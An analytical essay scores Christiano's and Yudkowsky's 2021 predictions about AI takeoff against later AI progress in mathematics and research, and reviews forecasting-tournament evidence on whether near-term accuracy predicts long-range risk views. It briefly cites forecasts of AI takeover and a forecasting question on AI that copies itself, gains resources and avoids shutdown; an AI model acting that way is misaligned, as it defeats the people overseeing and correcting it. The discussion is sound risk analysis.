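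Christiano and Yudkowsky both made statements in 2021 that fit the later development of reasoning models. Christiano mentioned changing what training rewards, and he expected AI to improve at reasoning through larger models, known training methods and simple ways of using more computing power when a model answers. One of the design changes he asked Yudkowsky to rate was "internal stochastic actions trained with reinforce", which means letting a model take random intermediate steps and rewarding those that turn out well. Companies train reasoning models in a similar way. Yudkowsky said the change sounded large, though he wasn't sure he was imagining it correctly.

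He also said that tripling the text a model could consider at once would be no big deal, but a hundredfold increase would be "more of a game-changer". GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens (word fragments). By early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million, nearly 500 times as many.

Christiano's description fits somewhat better, because the transformer is still in use and companies later adopted methods he named. But if a change in how a model learns counts as a large change, Yudkowsky can fairly say that a large change was needed. They could have avoided this ambiguity by agreeing on whether new training methods count as new designs.

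Yudkowsky made one specific guess about surface abilities in late November 2021. He thought a model of GPT-3's size already understood enough to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, if someone could find the right way to train it. Much smaller models now translate very well, so he was probably right that size wasn't the obstacle. But he gave no date, and Christiano had said good translation from a model of that size wouldn't surprise him.

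### Mathematics in 2026

Christiano was clearly wrong about theorem proving. In November 2021, his median guess, made almost without thinking, was that in five years AI would solve 10% of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist. The shortlist contains about thirty candidates for the exam, and he excluded geometry and one kind of inequality, which he thought were easier for machines. In July 2025, AI solved four of the five problems on the exam that weren't geometry. He also wrote that neither theorem proving nor automated research would reach human level within five years, and that people would have "crappy versions" of both.

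For most of that period, this still looked possible. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the Olympiad golds didn't necessarily mean AI would make important progress in research, since Olympiad problems have known answers. As late as about August 2026, according to a comment on Understanding AI, AI had solved three of a set of 50 open research problems collected by Epoch AI, mostly the less interesting ones. OpenAI had also tried the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without success.

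On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions, another 27% settle special cases, and at least three are of Fields Medal standard. On 20 November, days before Christiano's five years ended, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

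Mathematicians were surprised too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that one of OpenAI's results had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as possible. Both sides could cite Sauer's example. An AI that applies one idea to such different problems seems to have some of the generality that Yudkowsky talks about, but the idea came from earlier human papers.

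### Trend break or not

Measured by famous problems solved per year, the 2026 results are a huge break from the earlier trend. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Mathematicians had averaged fewer than one a year over that period and solved four in their best year, so the new pace was at least 68 times the old average and 16 times the old record. Someone extending the old trend would have expected 32 solutions to take more than thirty years.

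A steady rise in AI's ability could still have caused this jump. Lists of famous open problems contain only the ones left after people solved the easier ones. Suppose the hardest problem people have solved has a difficulty of 100, and a hundred open problems are spread evenly from 101 to 200. An AI that starts with an ability of 60 and gains 20 points a year would solve none of them in its first two years, because it would only have reached 100. In the third year it would solve twenty, although its ability had grown by the same amount each year.

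The number of results also depends on how many problems a company tries. OpenAI posed about 4,000 and got full solutions to about 6% of them. AI had solved the same share of Epoch AI's 50 problems in August. The two sets weren't equally hard, and OpenAI's included some much more important successes, so the AI had probably improved. But much of the difference between three solutions and more than two hundred came from the number of problems tried.

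Christiano prefers to plot progress against effort, which makes the results harder to classify. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on the whole set, a tiny amount for such a company. Developing the model cost far more, though, and companies had been increasing that kind of spending for years. Finding out whether mathematical ability jumped relative to effort would require testing successive models on the same problems and comparing their results with the full cost of developing each model.

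*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), a research note, judged that mathematics was probably speeding up but was hard to benchmark. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but this is weak evidence of their value. The note found a similar difficulty with software security, where reports of the most serious flaws had risen less than reports of flaws in general. djbinder's list is a better measure of value because it contains only problems that mathematicians often discuss, and it is also the measure on which progress jumped most.

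AI's output in mathematics broke from its trend, but nobody has established whether its underlying ability did too. METR's time horizons for software tasks stayed close to their trend over the same period. It is therefore plausible that mathematical ability also improved steadily and output jumped once that ability passed a threshold, though ability in mathematics needn't have followed the same path as ability in software.

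In discussing such a break with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that large gains from new methods would count for more if the task looked economically valuable. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some of their ideas to become useful eventually. By this standard, the break is weaker evidence against Christiano's view. But Christiano also said that AI that looks very smart and adds little value would be a sign of Yudkowsky's world. AI in mathematics in 2026 fits that description, though AI in coding doesn't.

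The Riemann hypothesis is the only case here for which both men gave numbers. Compared with Christiano's one in three, the result favors Yudkowsky by 1.2 to 1 at his lower figure of 40% and by about 2 to 1 at his higher figure of 65%. They never agreed on terms, so a judge would have to decide whether a proof by a person working with AI counts. These ratios shouldn't simply be multiplied with the Olympiad result, because fast progress in mathematics made both outcomes more likely.

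### The passage through the human range

The bet Cotra suggested on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would have tested Yudkowsky's view better than anything else they discussed that September. On some of the problems, a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics had scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist had scored 90%. AI scored about 7% at the time.

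That summer, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had paid for forecasts of future scores on MATH. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022 and 52% by the middle of 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, nearly four times the forecast for that date and almost the forecast for 2025. Christiano never gave a number for MATH. Yudkowsky had declined to predict a break from the trend, but if he had bet on one against these forecasters, he would have won when Minerva's score came out.

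This is better evidence of a trend break than EfficientZero, because people had specified the measure and published their forecasts beforehand. It supports Yudkowsky's general belief that AI surprises forecasters more often than they expect.

OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of MATH in September 2024, so AI took a little over two years to go from the student's level to beyond the medallist's. A similar climb took about four years in Go and decades in chess. Sixteen months after the Olympiad golds, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

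This transition was shorter than earlier ones, which fits Yudkowsky's statement that they would keep getting shorter. It also took years instead of decades, as Christiano had predicted.

### Automated research

In September 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano what shouldn't happen before world output had doubled over four years. One of Christiano's answers was automated researchers that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. Of his predictions, this one probably comes closest to testing his central claim about takeoff, and it may already be failing.

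In March 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that a paper written by its AI system had passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. People chose the broad topic and which papers to submit, but the system proposed the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text. World output was growing at an ordinary pace at the time.

Christiano could reply that he meant a researcher that could reliably do most of what people in the field did in 2020, not one that could occasionally produce an acceptable workshop paper. METR's finding that models still design poor evaluations supports this reply. He also allowed that such systems might appear at the start of the four-year doubling. If those four years began in January 2026 and output grew by 3.3% in the first, it would have to grow by about 25% a year in the other three to double.

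His forecast that automated research would stay below human level until late 2026 has held up better than his theorem-proving forecast, because research still relies heavily on people to choose what to study and judge the results.

### What the two men say now

Christiano's views on timing have changed a great deal. In February 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

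Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also said that AI companies should stop their work on better algorithms "right now". By then he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

This does not mean that Christiano has adopted Yudkowsky's account of takeoff. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, and he said in 2021 that the basic reason to fear misaligned AI had little to do with speed. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano expects AI itself to accelerate progress, which he predicted would happen around the crossover.

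A takeover by late 2029 would still fit poorly with Christiano's old test, because world output would have to start growing at an unprecedented rate almost immediately to complete a full four-year doubling first. A takeover before output had doubled in a single year wouldn't strictly refute the test. But when Yudkowsky asked in 2021 about the world being transformed as early as 2025, Christiano said this would mean some of his important assumptions had failed.

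Christiano's 10% can be scored, but one year will provide little evidence. If no takeover happens in 2027, that outcome would favor a forecast of 1% over his by only 1.1 to 1. "High risk" over three years is harder to score because it has no number attached. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to about 27% over three years, but he may expect the risk to rise as AI improves.

Yudkowsky's position has changed less. In their 2025 book, he and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die, and they want governments to agree to stop its development. They still consider the date unpredictable, so they give no yearly figure to compare with Christiano's.

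## Whether short-range accuracy shows whom to trust about the long range

Christiano was right about investment in AI and wrong about theorem proving, and Yudkowsky was slightly more accurate about the Olympiad. These results help show whom to believe about the long range only if accuracy on near-term questions is evidence of accuracy on distant ones. Christiano assumed that it is when he asked for near-term predictions.

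Short-range accuracy could be evidence about the long range in two ways. First, someone who forecasts the next few years well may be a skilled forecaster, and the skill may carry over to the distant future. It may also not carry over, as skill at predicting tomorrow's rain may not extend to predicting the climate of 2100. Second, a near event may bear on a theory about the distant future, whoever made the forecast. For example, a measurement of how much heat carbon dioxide traps bears on the climate of 2100.

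The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has looked for both kinds of link among large numbers of forecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts, explained them, and tried to persuade each other in teams.

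Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore paid for persuasive arguments, for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and for guessing what other participants would say. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts about AI:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
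| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Few participants changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Yet those most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Yudkowsky described this situation in 2021, saying that two views can make similar predictions for years before they diverge.

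Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation for why people who felt strongly about AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These people may have looked for evidence to confirm their beliefs, and felt freer to do so when no result could soon embarrass them. But we can't infer this from the pattern alone, because someone with a correct theory of a late, sudden change would make the same forecasts, just as someone who knows about boiling would predict the same temperatures as everyone else up to 100°C.

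The sample of experts was also skewed. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out.

### The questions that have come due

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred. Three of these outcomes are scores on the tests MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

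| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Favours the experts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so the true ratio may be closer to 4 to 1. Both groups were too cautious. The Olympiad result favours Christiano's 8% forecast over the superforecasters' by 3.5 to 1 and Yudkowsky's 16% over theirs by 7 to 1, although the superforecasters gave their figure some months later and had more information.

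The experts' advantage disappeared outside AI. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

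Christiano's method did well. A simple rule that extended the current trend was more accurate than the individual forecasters, and even the median of everyone's forecasts was no more accurate than the rule. But many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which are easier to predict by extending the trend.

The Institute found that the people who had done best on these questions did not hold different views about 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers.

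This does not rule out a modest link between forecasting skill and views on risk. Luck plays a large part in a score based on 38 questions. If skill accounts for a sixth of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would show up as about 0.12. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, and a link with skill is harder to detect among people who differ little in skill.

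Even a strong correlation between short-range accuracy and forecasts for 2100 would show only what accurate forecasters believe, not that they are right. The best forecasters disagreed with each other about the risk from AI roughly as much as everyone else did. If they had all put it near zero, outsiders would have had some reason to follow them.

Participants who were best at predicting what other participants would say gave lower estimates of every risk. The Institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting, but people may score well on it mostly because their own views are close to the average. By contrast, a commenter on the announcement noted that several of the strongest performers in Scott Alexander's yearly forecasting contests put the risk from AI higher than the superforecasters did, though he admitted that he was picking from a handful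 of cases.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the Institute plans to compare accuracy over two, eight and about thirty years. Until then, nobody knows whether the people who did well by 2025 will still be ahead.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

Critics of the tournament doubted that the two sides had engaged with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. He hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought the organisers should have focused the debate on a few questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading it over 59.

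In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended most of them. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated video calls in which each side had to summarise the other's position, which both could do well by the end.

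The sceptics and the worried group still disagreed. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the people who lowered their figures attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI that spring.

The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how far each answer would move a forecast, weighted by how likely that answer was. A question can therefore score low either because no answer would change anyone's forecast much or because everyone already expects the same answer. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and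 avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. By the study's measure, this question is worth about 2% as much to her as knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which made it a good question by the worried group's standards.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. These are the median answers on five of them, with each group's estimate of the risk by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't:

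| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / no, worried group | Risk if yes / no, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators such as METR find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
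| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages over 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about METR was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides the most. For a typical pair, with one person from each side, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, said he was saddest to find so little evidence for the idea that short-term expectations explained the dispute.

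Part of the reason is arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Likewise, someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 50%. Two people this confident in opposite directions each expect the coming evidence to leave their estimates roughly unchanged, and at least one of them will be surprised.

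The sceptics thought it twice as likely as the worried group did that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. Unless the question had very demanding terms, the many proofs in the autumn of 2026 have met them, which favours the sceptics by 2 to 1. The tournament's benchmark questions, by contrast, gave more reason to trust the worried group. Neither group had expected the answer on mathematics to matter much for 2100.

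Economic growth, Christiano's preferred measure, was not very informative as a near-term question but was much more informative over a longer period. The most informative question for the worried group was whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, which they gave a 43% chance. The sceptics gave it a 2% chance and would have changed their forecasts only slightly on learning the answer.

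The two groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They disagreed about when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics seem to have expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that runs the world, a far slower takeoff than Christiano has ever predicted.

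The study is also of limited use for judging the 2021 dispute. Christiano and Yudkowsky would both have been in the worried group, and a question that fails to separate sceptics from worriers could still separate the two of them. But the study does show that 22 capable people, with moderators and hundreds of hours between them, could not find a near-term question that settled much. That Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't find one in a few evenings of chat therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either was avoiding a test of his views.

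### Newer forecasts

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The results suggest that events do change people's forecasts, at least of how powerful AI will be and how soon. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected AI to outdo most professionals at nearly all their desk work by 2047, and the experts expected it by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts did, forecasting an Olympiad gold in 2035 rather than 2030. The panel has different experts, so this isn't simply a reversal between the same two groups, but over nine months the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did.

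Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability, but METR measured a model at just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

In another round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Rapid" here means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. A large part of takeoff would be over by then, so the result doesn't show that early signs of takeoff help predict the danger, even though the link between near-term progress and long-term risk looks much stronger than in the 2023 study.

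### Foxes and hedgehogs

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone forecast. Tetlock's earlier research is the best-known evidence on this. He scored 284 experts' forecasts about politics and economics over about twenty years. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk he gave, accuracy depended on how the experts thought, not on whether they were optimists or pessimists, or conservatives or liberals.

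Tetlock called experts with one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many smaller ideas "foxes", and he found that the foxes forecast better. Validea's *Forecasters are Usually Wrong, But Foxes Are Better At It* reports that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to fit almost anything into their theory. Tetlock did credit hedgehogs with occasionally getting a far-fetched prediction right when nobody else did, though many of their other far-fetched predictions were wrong.

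In Tetlock's terms, Yudkowsky looks like a hedgehog. He uses a few ideas about intelligence to explain chimpanzees, nuclear piles, GPT-3 and the end of the world, and his after-the-fact explanation of GPT-3 is the kind Tetlock warned about. Christiano looks more like a fox because he tends to spread probability over many futures, though he too relies on one broad belief about how technologies mature.

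This is a limited reason to be warier of Yudkowsky's confidence. Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections, wars and economies, for which nobody has a theory as reliable as those in physics. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse from a single theory of gravity is also a hedgehog by this definition, but will be right to the minute. The finding therefore counts against Yudkowsky to the extent that his theory of intelligence is more like a theory of politics than a theory of gravity. It is safer to assume that it is, because nobody has tested it well.

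The time range of the evidence is also a problem. In the later tournaments that made superforecasters famous, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

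That is some of the best evidence for Christiano's assumption. It suggests that when knowledge of a subject helps people forecast its near future, it also helps them forecast further ahead. But the link is across subjects, and doesn't show that the individual who forecast best over two years also forecast best over 25. Nuclear weapons programmes also change slowly and have a history to forecast from, neither of which is true of takeoff.

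Researchers can't easily get better evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years to produce a result. In the meantime, supporters and skeptics of long-range forecasting each cite a few old predictions whose outcomes support their view.

### How far a good record carries

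A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the link matters. Suppose that either Christiano or Yudkowsky is right about takeoff, and that an outsider starts out trusting them equally. After the Olympiad bet, the outsider thinks there is a 67% chance that Yudkowsky is the better near-term forecaster. The effect on trust in his account of takeoff depends on how often the better near-term forecaster is also right about the end:

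| How often the better near-term forecaster is right about the end | Trust in Yudkowsky on takeoff after the Olympiad bet | Trust if his near-term record were 95% conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 52% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 77% |

If short-range and long-range accuracy are as weakly linked as the tournament suggests, even an overwhelming record on short-range questions would barely change whom to trust about the long range. Nobody has measured how strong the link really is, but the burden of proof is on anyone who assumes it is stronger.

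These findings help Yudkowsky answer Christiano's demand. He said that the near future might look much the same on both accounts. The studies make that easier to believe, because people with very different views of 2100 often agreed about the next few years. His silence on those years is therefore weak evidence against his long-range view.

The near-zero correlation doesn't support that view, though. It is just as compatible with the sceptics being right about 2100 as with the worried group being right, and most of the worried group were far less certain of disaster than he is. If accuracy over a few years is a poor guide to accuracy over the long range, then his own successes, including his 16% on the Olympiad, his early attention to AI and the points he got right against Hanson, are weak evidence about whether a fast takeoff is coming.

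Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts is a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's estimates on trust, but a poor reason to believe the opposite of what he says about AI. Similarly, Christiano's accurate forecasts about investment do little to support his account of takeoff.

Near-term events can still be evidence about the two accounts of takeoff, whether or not either man is a good forecaster. Examples include measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research and of how well it handles unfamiliar problems.
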